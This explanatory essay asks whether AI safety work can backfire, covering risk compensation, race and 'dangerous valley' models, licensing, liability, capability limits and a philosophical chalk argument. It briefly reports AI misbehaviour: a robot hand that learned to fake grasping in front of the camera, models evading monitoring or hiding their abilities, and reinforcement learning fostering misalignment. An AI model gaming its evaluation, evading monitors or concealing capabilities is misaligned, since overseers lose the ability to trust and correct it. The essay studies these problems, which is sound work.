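Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence of risk compensation in NASCAR. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If accidents also rose by 2%, injuries would still fall by about 8%, so the extra accidents would offset 18% of the safety gain. Five drivers with long careers also had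 more accidents as their cars became safer, so the result did not come only from reckless newcomers.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule that required racing drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, according to the passage that Econlib quotes, but accidents per race increased. Pope and Tollison also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, who weren't wearing the restraints.

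*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that drivers' behavior fully offset Formula One's safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to compensate, since going slightly faster can win a race, whereas a commuter taking the same risk might save only a minute. Drivers sometimes cancel out the entire safety benefit, but measured compensation is usually partial, and on ordinary roads it is often too small to detect.

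### Drivers who supervise a machine

With partial automation, drivers can compensate in a different way, by paying less attention. Volvo's Pilot Assist steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial in which people were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. Two of the three groups became less attentive after the first two weeks, and the third was highly distracted from the start.

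IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes drivers checking their phones or eating sandwiches. Many people using Tesla's Autopilot soon learned when its reminders to pay attention would come. These studies measured distraction rather than crashes, so they can't show how much of the safety benefit drivers gave up.

Passengers in a fully driverless car don't drive, so Maheshri and Winston expect riskier driving to matter much less, although passengers will still choose where and when to travel. But the developer that runs the cars then decides how much risk to take, and it can compensate too. When its software improves, it can send cars out in heavier rain or onto faster roads.

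### One developer's choice

The economist Philip Trammell modelled that decision in 2024, using a single AI developer whose system might cause an existential catastrophe, one that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. S is the amount of safety work, which other people have already done. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The probability that no catastrophe occurs is

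P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. With no deployment, C is zero and survival is certain. More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it for any given C.

If catastrophe occurs, the developer gets nothing. If not, it gets C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the system. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so one more unit of C is always worth one more unit of benefit. The developer therefore maximises

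V = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Differentiating with respect to C gives

dV/dC = e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. The bracket is positive while C + k is less than S and negative once C + k is greater. The developer therefore does best at

C = S − k

as long as S exceeds k. If S is no greater than k, even a little capability costs more in risk than it is worth, and the developer chooses zero.

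Substituting the best choice into the first formula gives the chance of survival:

P = e^(k/S − 1)

If k is positive, the probability of survival falls as safety work (S) increases. With k = 1, survival is certain at S = 1, because the developer deploys nothing. At S = 2 the developer deploys one unit of capability, and the probability falls to 0.61. At S = 4 it deploys three, and the probability falls to 0.47.

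If the developer had kept C at 1 when safety work doubled from 2 to 4, survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead it fell by 0.13, an offset of about 178%, so the safety work backfired. The developer made no mistake by its own standards, because its expected benefit rose from about 1.2 to 1.9, but everyone else shared the added risk.

If k is zero, meaning that the developer considers going without its system as bad as catastrophe, the probability of survival stays at about 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, because riskier use exactly cancels the benefit. Safety work improves survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer would rather face catastrophe than go without the system.

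### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains this result by comparing the developer to a shopper choosing between carrots and potatoes. The developer chooses between capability and survival, and more capability means a lower chance of survival. Doubling the safety work is like halving the price of one vegetable, because the developer can then have twice as much capability with the same chance of survival. At a survival chance of 0.61, for example, it can have one unit of capability when S = 2 and two units when S = 4.

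When carrots are half price, a shopper will usually buy more of them, but might buy more, fewer or the same number of potatoes. When k is zero, the developer uses the whole benefit to gain capability, and survival stays the same. When k is positive, the developer goes further and gives up some survival.

This happens because C + k must equal S. When S doubles from 2 to 4, k stays at 1, so C has to triple from 1 to 3. The risk depends on C divided by S, which rises from a half to three quarters. Intuitively, a developer with little to gain from its system is careful to protect the life it already has. As the system becomes more valuable, that life is a smaller part of what the developer wants, so the developer becomes more willing to take risks.

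### Why flying became safe

In the model so far, benefit grows without limit as capability increases. In practice, extra capability or wider use eventually stops being worthwhile, even if it carries no risk. The table compares the unlimited case with one in which the developer has no use for more than 3 units, with k = 1 in both.

| Safety work, S | Capability, no limit | Survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival |
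|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, survival falls until the developer reaches 3 units, then recovers because the developer has no reason to respond to further safety work. Survival doesn't return to 0.61 until S reaches 6, so tripling safety work from 2 to 6 leaves survival unchanged but gives the developer three times the capability.

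Trammell uses aeroplanes as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be very few crashes. Early improvements made flying safe enough to become popular, so more people died in crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response. Doing so might make tickets slightly cheaper or shorten the safety briefing.

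The aeroplane also shows that a U-shape is not an argument against safety work. Few people would give up air travel to return to the safety of a world without it. But for a technology that could kill everyone, the bottom of the U matters much more, because there may be nobody left to make the later improvements.

Trammell identifies two conditions under which compensation is likely to be more than full. The developer must prefer life without the system to catastrophe, and fear of accidents must be making it use the system far less than it otherwise would. Airlines today don't meet the second condition. Racing drivers come closer, which may be why they compensate more than commuters. Trammell also suggests the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol partly because its danger keeps most people away. If heroin became only as harmful as alcohol, it might attract so many more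 users that it killed more people than it does now.

The exact numbers depend on the exponential formula, which Trammell chose for its simplicity. In the model, the developer also responds fully and immediately. Real developers take time to build and release more capable systems, and until they do, the safety work lowers the risk. Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases. The model is a counterexample to the common assumption that a rational response to safety work can never leave the risk higher than before, but it cannot show how strongly any real AI company would respond.

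### Are AI developers holding back?

The main objection to applying the model to AI is that developers may not be showing any restraint. If a company is already building and releasing the most capable systems it can, a safety improvement gives it nothing more to release. Such a company is at the limit of 3 in the table, where safety work simply raises survival. One early reader of Trammell's model argued that the world showed no meaningful restraint in 2024 and might never show any.

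Trammell partly agreed. He thought safety concerns were barely holding AI companies back, so the second condition was mostly unmet. But he expected this to change if companies became able to build systems that promised enormous benefits and carried large risks. He also suggested that some compensation might already have happened. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers makes them more reliable, and this may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

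Events in 2026 weaken the objection. In April Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it wanted to release models of that kind widely once it had better safeguards. The restriction is restraint in Trammell's sense, and under the company's plan, safety work would lead to wider use.

However, a company may limit a release for reasons other than fear, such as lacking the computing power to serve everyone or wanting to stop rivals from copying its model. It can also keep using the model internally and train a stronger one, which limits deployment but not capability. The 2026 cases therefore support the second condition for some decisions about release. They are much weaker evidence that fear of accidents is slowing the development of stronger models, and they don't show that wider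 release after better safeguards would increase total harm.

The same reader also argued that safety work could help even if risk compensation is strong. If companies start to hold back, the greatest danger may come from whichever company underestimates the risk most. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, so it could restrain that company.

### Safety work that is harder to offset

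Trammell concludes from the model that, if the only aim is to avoid catastrophe, safety work is more valuable when a developer will need a long time to respond to it. It also helps if the work makes a system safer at the capability level its developer was going to deploy anyway, without making a much more capable system easier to release.

To see why, suppose the system also carries a 10% risk of catastrophe that does not depend on its capability, perhaps because thieves could steal it. The probability of survival is then 0.9 × e^(−C/S). If the developer is already committed to deploying some version, removing that 10% risk multiplies the expected benefit of every choice of C by the same factor, so the best C stays the same and none of the gain in survival is lost. Raising S, however, makes high capability relatively more attractive, which causes the offset.

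This advice can conflict with other good reasons for choosing a project. Companies already put a lot of work into systems they are about to release, so an outsider may only do work the company would have done anyway. Work on more capable future systems has less competition, but it is more likely to encourage their release.

Risk compensation also depends on how much developers value life without the system. When safety work mainly makes capability easier to achieve, Trammell expects less compensation from developers who place a low value on life without the system, because they were already taking large risks. The opposite is expected when safety work mainly makes survival easier to achieve, with less compensation from developers who place a high value on it.

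He also favours safety improvements that developers underestimate. If a developer with S = 4 believes that S is 8, it will choose 7 units of capability instead of 3, and the true chance of survival will be 0.17 instead of 0.47. Hiding safety improvements would avoid this overconfidence, but it is rarely practical because a developer has to know about an improvement to use it.

Correcting the developer's belief is more practical. A test that revealed the true level of safety would raise survival from 0.17 back to 0.47 without making the system safer. A regulator could go further by combining safety work with a limit on capability. At S = 4, limiting capability to 1 unit would raise survival to 0.78, which is what the safety work would have achieved if the developer had not responded to it.

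## Competing developers and harm that falls on others

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals and gains nothing if its system causes a catastrophe. Real AI companies compete, and most of the harm from an accident may fall on people outside the company. Either condition can cancel the benefit of a safety advance, even if every company acts rationally.

### How rivals turn safety into performance

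Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns to use it, but a few years later the systems on the market are just as risky as before. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from December 2022, addresses this puzzle using a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains how the model could account for this outcome.

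For each level of safety, there is a highest level of performance that a company can achieve. The designs that reach it form a frontier, where a company can improve safety or performance only by giving up some of the other. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and will earn more if no disaster happens.

A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance. If companies left performance unchanged, they would keep the full gain in safety. But they can also trade safety for higher performance, and a company that doesn't may lose customers to one that does. Competition can therefore use up the entire safety gain.

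This stops at the performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive no matter how much risk a company accepts. Safety gains last after a company reaches this boundary, as they did in Trammell's model once capability reached its limit. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may do the most good when companies care little about safety and are therefore already at the boundary.

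Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same idea of a frontier and recommends expanding it, usually by improving the performance of a safe design. Some design choices improve both safety and performance. For example, models that reason in writing before they answer perform better and are easier to oversee. But even with a better frontier, each company still chooses which point on it to use.

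### A race between two developers

Competition can cancel a safety gain completely, as a calculation shows when it combines Trammell's survival formula with a simplified version of the race in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

Two developers choose levels of performance C₁ and C₂. They compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. With an amount S of safety work, the probability that no disaster occurs is

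P = e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S)

If there is a disaster, nobody wins the prize and each developer loses d. The first developer's expected payoff is therefore

V₁ = P × C₁/(C₁ + C₂) − (1 − P) × d

Raising C₁ improves its chance of winning but also makes disaster more likely. When both developers choose the same performance C, neither has a reason to change it if

1/(4C) = (1/2 + d)/S

The left side is the extra chance of winning from one more unit of performance. The right side is the added risk, 1/S, multiplied by what the developer would lose in a disaster, which is its half share of the prize plus d. Solving for C gives

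C = S/(2 + 4d) and P = e^(−1/(1 + 2d))

The chance of avoiding disaster depends on d, the developers' loss if one occurs, but not on S. If safety work doubles, both developers double their performance and the risk stays the same. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.37 if d is zero, 0.72 if d equals the value of the prize, and 0.95 if d is ten times that value.

The table adds a performance boundary of 3 units for each developer.

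| Safety work, S | Performance, d = 0 | No disaster | Performance, d = 1 | No disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.90 |

Tripling safety work from 6 to 18 nearly doubles the chance of avoiding disaster when developers would lose nothing in a disaster, but has no effect when they would lose something. This fits Modeling Cooperation's conclusion, but it's no reason to prefer careless developers, because the extra safety work only raises their chance of avoiding disaster to that of careful ones.

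In this example, competition cancels the safety gain but never raises the risk above its original level. Modeling Cooperation says that total risk can rise in the original model, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. It calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and the result highly unlikely in practice. The original model also leaves out that a safety advance may encourage researchers to push the performance boundary outwards, which would bring back some of the risk.

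Some products offer little opportunity to trade safety for performance. Jensen and colleagues note that people are unlikely to buy a driverless car unless it is both safe and capable. But they add that the tradeoff returns when a company decides where its cars may drive themselves. Allowing them onto city streets as well as highways makes them more useful but harder to keep safe.

### The dangerous valley

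A developer without rivals may still deploy a system too early if other people would bear most of the harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley problem. A very unsafe system stays off the market because even a selfish developer would lose from deploying it. A very safe system benefits everyone. In between, a system is safe enough for the developer to profit but not safe enough for society to gain.

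Deploying an AI agent might be worth 10 to its developer and 20 to society as a whole, including the developer. An accident would do 1,000 worth of harm to society, including 100 to the developer. The developer would gain from deployment if the risk of an accident were below 10%, since 10% of 100 is 10, but society would gain only if the risk were below 2%.

| Accident risk | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Deployed? | Result for society |
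|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | no | 0 |
| 9% | 1 | yes | −70 |
| 5% | 5 | yes | −30 |
| 1% | 9 | yes | 10 |

Safety work that cuts the agent's risk from 15% to 5% leaves society 30 worse off, because developers start using the agent once its risk falls below 10%. If engineers cut the risk to 1%, society ends up 10 better off than it would be without the agent. Every further reduction in risk helps once the agent is in use, so the valley applies only to systems that developers are still holding back.

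Counting harm alone would be too strict a test here. Even at a risk of 1%, expected harm rises from 0 to 10. That is backfire by definition, but society gets 20 in return.

The valley exists because the developer receives half of the benefit and bears only a tenth of the harm. If the agent were worth 100 to society instead of 20, the developer would receive a tenth of the benefit and bear a tenth of the harm, both thresholds would be 10%, and the valley would disappear. If it were worth 300, society would gain at any risk below 30%, and the developer would be too cautious. Guest and colleagues suspect that AI companies keep more of the benefits than of the risks, but they didn't try to measure either share. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a real system has a valley or how wide it is.

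The same problem can arise before a system goes on sale. A model that is capable enough might be dangerous during training, so a company can enter the valley by deciding to start or continue a training run. It can also enter by mistake if it underestimates the risk.

Guest and colleagues describe three other ways in which alignment work could backfire:

- It can speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards. Training on human ratings made GPT-4 more useful, for instance, which gave OpenAI more money to build its successors. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had already proposed judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities.
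- It can create a false sense of security. Researchers once trained a robot hand to grasp objects, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it was holding it.
- It can help someone with bad intentions. A totalitarian government could use an AI system that reliably does what it wants for mass surveillance.

They nevertheless call alignment work extremely valuable and expect public support for it to be highly beneficial if precautions are taken. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the valley partly supports it, because stopping halfway is dangerous and more safety work leads out the far side.

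### Does safety research slow only cautious companies?

According to a 2026 argument, safety research without regulation can leave the most reckless company in the lead. Its premises are that more capable companies improve their systems faster, that cautious companies develop more slowly than reckless ones, that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that without regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards outside researchers recommend. If so, each new safeguard would slow the cautious companies further, and the reckless ones would use their lead to attract investment and automate more of their research.

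A lead may not keep growing. Better models bring in money and help researchers build the next ones, but success also attracts challengers. Guest and colleagues recall that after ChatGPT appeared, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products. The argument's author also concedes that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their differences over safety.

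There is better evidence that caution slows developers down. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to improve safety and security, and says that the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to emphasise this harm, but such a pause would almost certainly set a company back. Other safety work does not put a company at a disadvantage. For example, a company that had refused to train its chatbot on human ratings would have had a worse product.

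If two companies have equally capable systems and the same safety tools, the more reckless one is more dangerous almost by definition. But the comparison here is between a reckless leader in a world with a lot of safety research and a more cautious leader in a world with less. The reckless leader could pose the smaller risk if the research made its systems much easier to control.

The premise that companies adopt safety advances unevenly is true of only some research. A method that makes AI both safer and more useful will spread to every company. A longer series of tests before release will probably spread only among cautious companies, because it delays sales and customers never notice it. The safety-performance tradeoff model assumes instead that everyone adopts the advance, so the two arguments apply to different work. Companies may turn the safety gains from cheap methods into extra performance,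 while expensive methods may put the companies that use them at a disadvantage.

The argument is most convincing for costly safeguards with no commercial benefit, but even there it doesn't imply that researchers should do less. Research that makes a test cheaper reduces the competitive disadvantage of running it, and evidence that a safeguard is necessary gives regulators something to require. The author recommends spending more on policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets.

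Another response would be to help the cautious companies keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested this in their model by giving one developer cheaper computing power. A large enough subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely, because a modest subsidy can give that developer more computing power without ending the race. The result also depends on the prize for winning being fixed. If a more capable system were worth more, even an unchallenged leader would have a reason to keep pushing for greater capability.

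### Licences and liability

In the dangerous valley example, a regulator could refuse to license any agent with an accident risk above 2%. Society would then avoid the loss of 30 when the risk is 5% and keep the gain of 10 when it is 1%. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing because a government's interests may be closer to society's than a company's are.

The difficulty is measuring the risk. If a regulator couldn't tell whether an agent's risk was 5% or 1%, and thought the two equally likely, it should block the agent, because allowing the agent would bring an expected loss of 10. Better tests would let the regulator approve the safe agents while still blocking the dangerous ones.

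Liability doesn't require a regulator to estimate the risk in advance. If the developer had to pay 500 after an accident instead of 100, it would deploy only below a risk of 2%, the level below which society gains. If it had to pay the full 1,000, it would hold back any agent with a risk above 1%, including those between 1% and 2% that would benefit society, because it receives only half of the benefit.

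Legal liability can't make a company pay more than it has. If a developer's total assets are worth 100, a court judgment of 500 bankrupts it just as a judgment of 100 would, so the prospect of the larger judgment doesn't change its decision. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge the developer for the risk beforehand. Neither liability nor insurance would work for a catastrophe so large that no insurer could cover it or no court survived it.

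A third possibility is to reduce what the developer stands to gain. Guest and colleagues suggest a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would share profits above some very high level. If such a clause cut the developer's benefit from 10 to 2, the developer would again deploy only if the risk was below 2%. But ordinary profits wouldn't trigger the clause, so it wouldn't discourage a developer from deploying a dangerous system that was only moderately profitable.

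By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three bills that use some of these remedies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main method | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|
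| FRONTIER Act | evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | approval required before release | independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | binding standards, liability and limits on capability growth | government evaluators inside companies |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence in the example. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the uneven-adoption argument's assumption of weak governance no longer describes the United States very well. A White House body called the SI Force has also given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

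The SAFE AI Act addresses both competition between developers and harm to others. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would restrain every company under its authority at once. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, which could catch some of the risk that arises before a product goes on sale.

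Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. None of the bills would remove competition from abroad. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little to outcompete their rivals, which repeats the race between companies as a race between countries.

### Limits on capability

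A legal limit on capability works like the performance boundary in the tradeoff model, except that a government can choose where to set it. In the race between two developers with S = 6 and d = 0, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.37. Limiting each developer to 1 unit of performance would raise it to 0.72. Doubling the safety work would then raise it to 0.85, because neither developer could respond by increasing performance.

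Jensen and colleagues studied a less direct restraint, a higher price for computing power. In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Performance p and the odds s that the developer avoids causing a disaster are

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power spent on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that spending is, while α and β measure how quickly it pays off as it grows. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds fall by 29%, say from 9 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1.

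A higher price for computing power then makes the race safer. If θ is below 1, with α and β unchanged, a higher price instead makes disaster more likely. The case for making computing power expensive therefore depends on the value of θ, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to directly limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI hasn't settled where the first limit should be or what a company would have to show to pass it. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called the proposal a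 fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That is too dismissive, but a limit that rises with every safety advance does let companies turn safety into performance, just as competition does. If performance may grow in proportion to safety work, the risk stays the same. The rule could still change how high that risk is, depending on who sets the limit. In the two-developer race, keeping combined performance at a twentieth of S would hold the chance of avoiding disaster at 95%, however much the technology improved, compared with 37% in the unregulated race with d = 0.

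The proposal also needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. A model that always chose among eight equally likely next words would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to a compute limit because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing power.

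Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on prediction alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

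Kaplan also warned that companies could adjust their training to make the number look worse without weakening the model. If the limit covered only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore move companies towards a riskier kind of progress.

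He also recommends tracking each model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together, these measures would be harder to sidestep than perplexity alone, and the last two track the danger more directly. But they require tests that work on models that may be trying to hide their abilities.

A voluntary agreement could stop developers from racing one another and still leave society in the dangerous valley. The developer in the example had no competitors but still deployed an agent with a 5% accident risk, because only a tenth of the harm would fall on it. Developers who agree on risk limits among themselves have the same reason to set them too high.

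## The argument that safety postpones failure until it is worse

In the dangerous valley, safety work does harm because it leads a developer to deploy. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work could do harm even if nobody changed their behavior because of it. If an AI system keeps getting more powerful and will eventually fail, a measure that only delays the failure makes it worse, because the system will be more powerful when it fails.

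### The climber and the chalk

In their example, a rock climber four feet off the ground asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain she will fall before she reaches the top, with or without the chalk. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. The chalk would get her high enough for the fall to kill her, so you should refuse.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will occur.
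2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The second and third premises are about averages, so individual exceptions do not refute the argument. The climber might fall from low down onto spikes or from high up onto pillows, but the chalk is still a bad idea if higher falls are worse on average. The three philosophers present the argument as a puzzle. They think the conclusion is highly implausible and ask which premise a defender of safety work would give up.

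On this argument, safety backfires even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. Trammell's developer responds to safety work by choosing more capability, and robotaxi passengers stop taking the bus, but the climber keeps climbing as before, and the chalk keeps her on the cliff for longer. A levee that holds for decades while a town grows behind it is a physical parallel, although the people building the town are responding to the levee.

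### Which failures and which safety measures

The three philosophers define a failure of AI as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although they think other definitions would also work. A robotaxi crash falls far short of that threshold, and it doesn't become deadlier as the software improves. A fault that affected every car in a fleet at once would fit the argument better, because the damage would grow with the size of the fleet.

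The philosophers exempt many ordinary precautions for a similar reason. Sterilising a scalpel does not make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking your front door does not lead to more dangerous burglaries. Aircraft maintenance checklists are less clear-cut, since they may have contributed to larger planes, whose crashes kill more people. The philosophers reply that the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this harm, but that they would worry more if we were on course to build vehicles that carried millions of people.

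One online commenter who had skimmed Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper objected that it seems to overlook the central safety measure under discussion, pausing or halting AI development. A halt would keep the climber where she is, so the third premise is false in that case. The objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it, and the philosophers mention a ban on some AI research as a policy their conclusion might support.

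### Can safety outpace danger?

Even if safety work makes disasters rarer, that alone does not answer the argument, because a longer wait for the next disaster gives AI more time to become powerful. To reject the first premise, an optimist has to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows. *AI Safety* describes three obstacles.

The argument holds that every safeguard depends on "bottlenecks" that can fail, such as the people who write the code, the regulators who set the rules and the devices that cut the power. It also holds that near-perfect safety requires very fine control. Hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, while someone who only wants to cause damage hardly needs to aim.

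The third obstacle concerns the hope that more powerful AI will also produce better safeguards. Even if safeguards match the dangers on average, the dangers will sometimes exceed them. A brief gap is enough for a disaster, and the later it comes, the worse it will be, because AI will be more powerful by then.

These obstacles make failure likely, but whether they make it certain depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of failure stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure within 300 years would be 95%. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total chance of failure would never reach 10%, even though every year would carry some risk. The bottlenecks matter because they might stop the risk from falling below some level. If it stopped falling at 0.1% a year, the chance of failure over the next 1,000 years would be 63%.

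Nobody has measured that minimum. Several fallible safeguards can also be much more reliable together than any one of them. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would all miss only one in a million if their failures were independent. The failures may be correlated, though, because an AI system clever enough to defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the others.

### Limiting the damage

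Someone who accepts that failure is certain could still try to make it less harmful, as a net would for the climber. The three philosophers do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they doubt that such measures could cope with the worst disasters, because the same fallible people and devices would have to carry them out, and because damage is often harder to repair than to cause. Anyone can throw a stone into a pond, for example, but cancelling out the ripples takes great precision. Some harms, such as deaths, cannot be repaired at all.

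They add that these measures could make things worse by spreading out the possible dates of failure. Suppose damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. If the failure were equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, its average date would still be year 10, but the average harm would be 125 units. The arithmetic is correct, but the paper gives no evidence that real measures spread out failures in this way.

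The philosophers then concede that climbing with handles fixed to the cliff "could be a great idea". The climber would get higher, but she could also grab a handle as she fell, so she might be hurt less despite the greater height. A monitoring system that prevents some AI failures and cuts others short would work like the handles, and a good deal of practical safety work aims at something similar.

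### Looking beyond the first failure

According to the remaining replies, which the philosophers group as "holism", safety measures do make the first failure worse, but the first failure is not what matters.

Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, because the terrorist now attacks the town first. But total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should still save the village.

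The philosophers reply that AI is different because later disasters are not certain, and an early one might lead people to prevent them. If losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself, the choice is harder. They are right, but this means we can't decide by the size of the first failure alone. We also have to estimate how likely an early disaster is to prevent a later one.

Another version of holism appeals to learning in the opposite direction. A worse first failure might teach us more, as a climber who breaks an ankle may learn more than one who gets a bruise. The philosophers answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This reply assumes that one climb doesn't affect the next, which anyone who appeals to learning denies. The philosophers also admit they have no decisive answer to the suggestion that a severe first failure would end all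 climbing, though they consider that suggestion naive.

Another reply is that AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The paper argues that this is too speculative to rely on, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. It accepts the same kind of reasoning for aeroplanes because humanity survives plane crashes.

### How much safety is enough?

The third premise is about when failure happens, but a safety measure can also make failure less likely to happen at all. Imagine an AI system that is weak in the first period, when a failure would do 10 units of harm, and powerful in the second, when a failure would do 100. Assume for now that a failure in the first period leads to a permanent ban. If p is the chance of failure in the first period and q is the chance in the second, provided the system gets that far, expected harm is

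H = 10p + 100(1 − p)q

Suppose that without the safety measure, p is 50% and q is 100%, so expected harm is 55. A measure that cuts p to 10% but leaves q at 100% raises expected harm to 91. The philosophers' argument holds in this case because failure is still certain but now usually happens when the system is powerful.

If the measure also lowers q, expected harm is 1 + 90q, which is less than the 55 expected without the measure when q is below 60%. The measure therefore has to cut the total chance of failure from 100% to less than 64%, which is a large reduction but far from eliminating failure. Making the later failure far more harmful barely changes the threshold for q. Even if that failure did a million units of harm, the measure would be worthwhile once q fell below about 56%, because the system would have reached the second period half the time without it.

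The standard is higher if an early failure was nearly certain. With p at 95% before the measure, q has to fall below 15%.

The assumption of a ban matters even more. Let s be the chance that an early failure leads to one. If it doesn't, the system continues into the second period and can fail again, so

H = 10p + 100(1 − sp)q

| Chance of a ban after an early failure, s | Harm without the measure | Harm if the measure only delays failure | Later risk at which the measure breaks even |
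|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 105 | 101 | helps even at 100% |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 95 | 99 | 96% |
| 50% | 80 | 96 | 83% |
| 100% | 55 | 91 | 60% |

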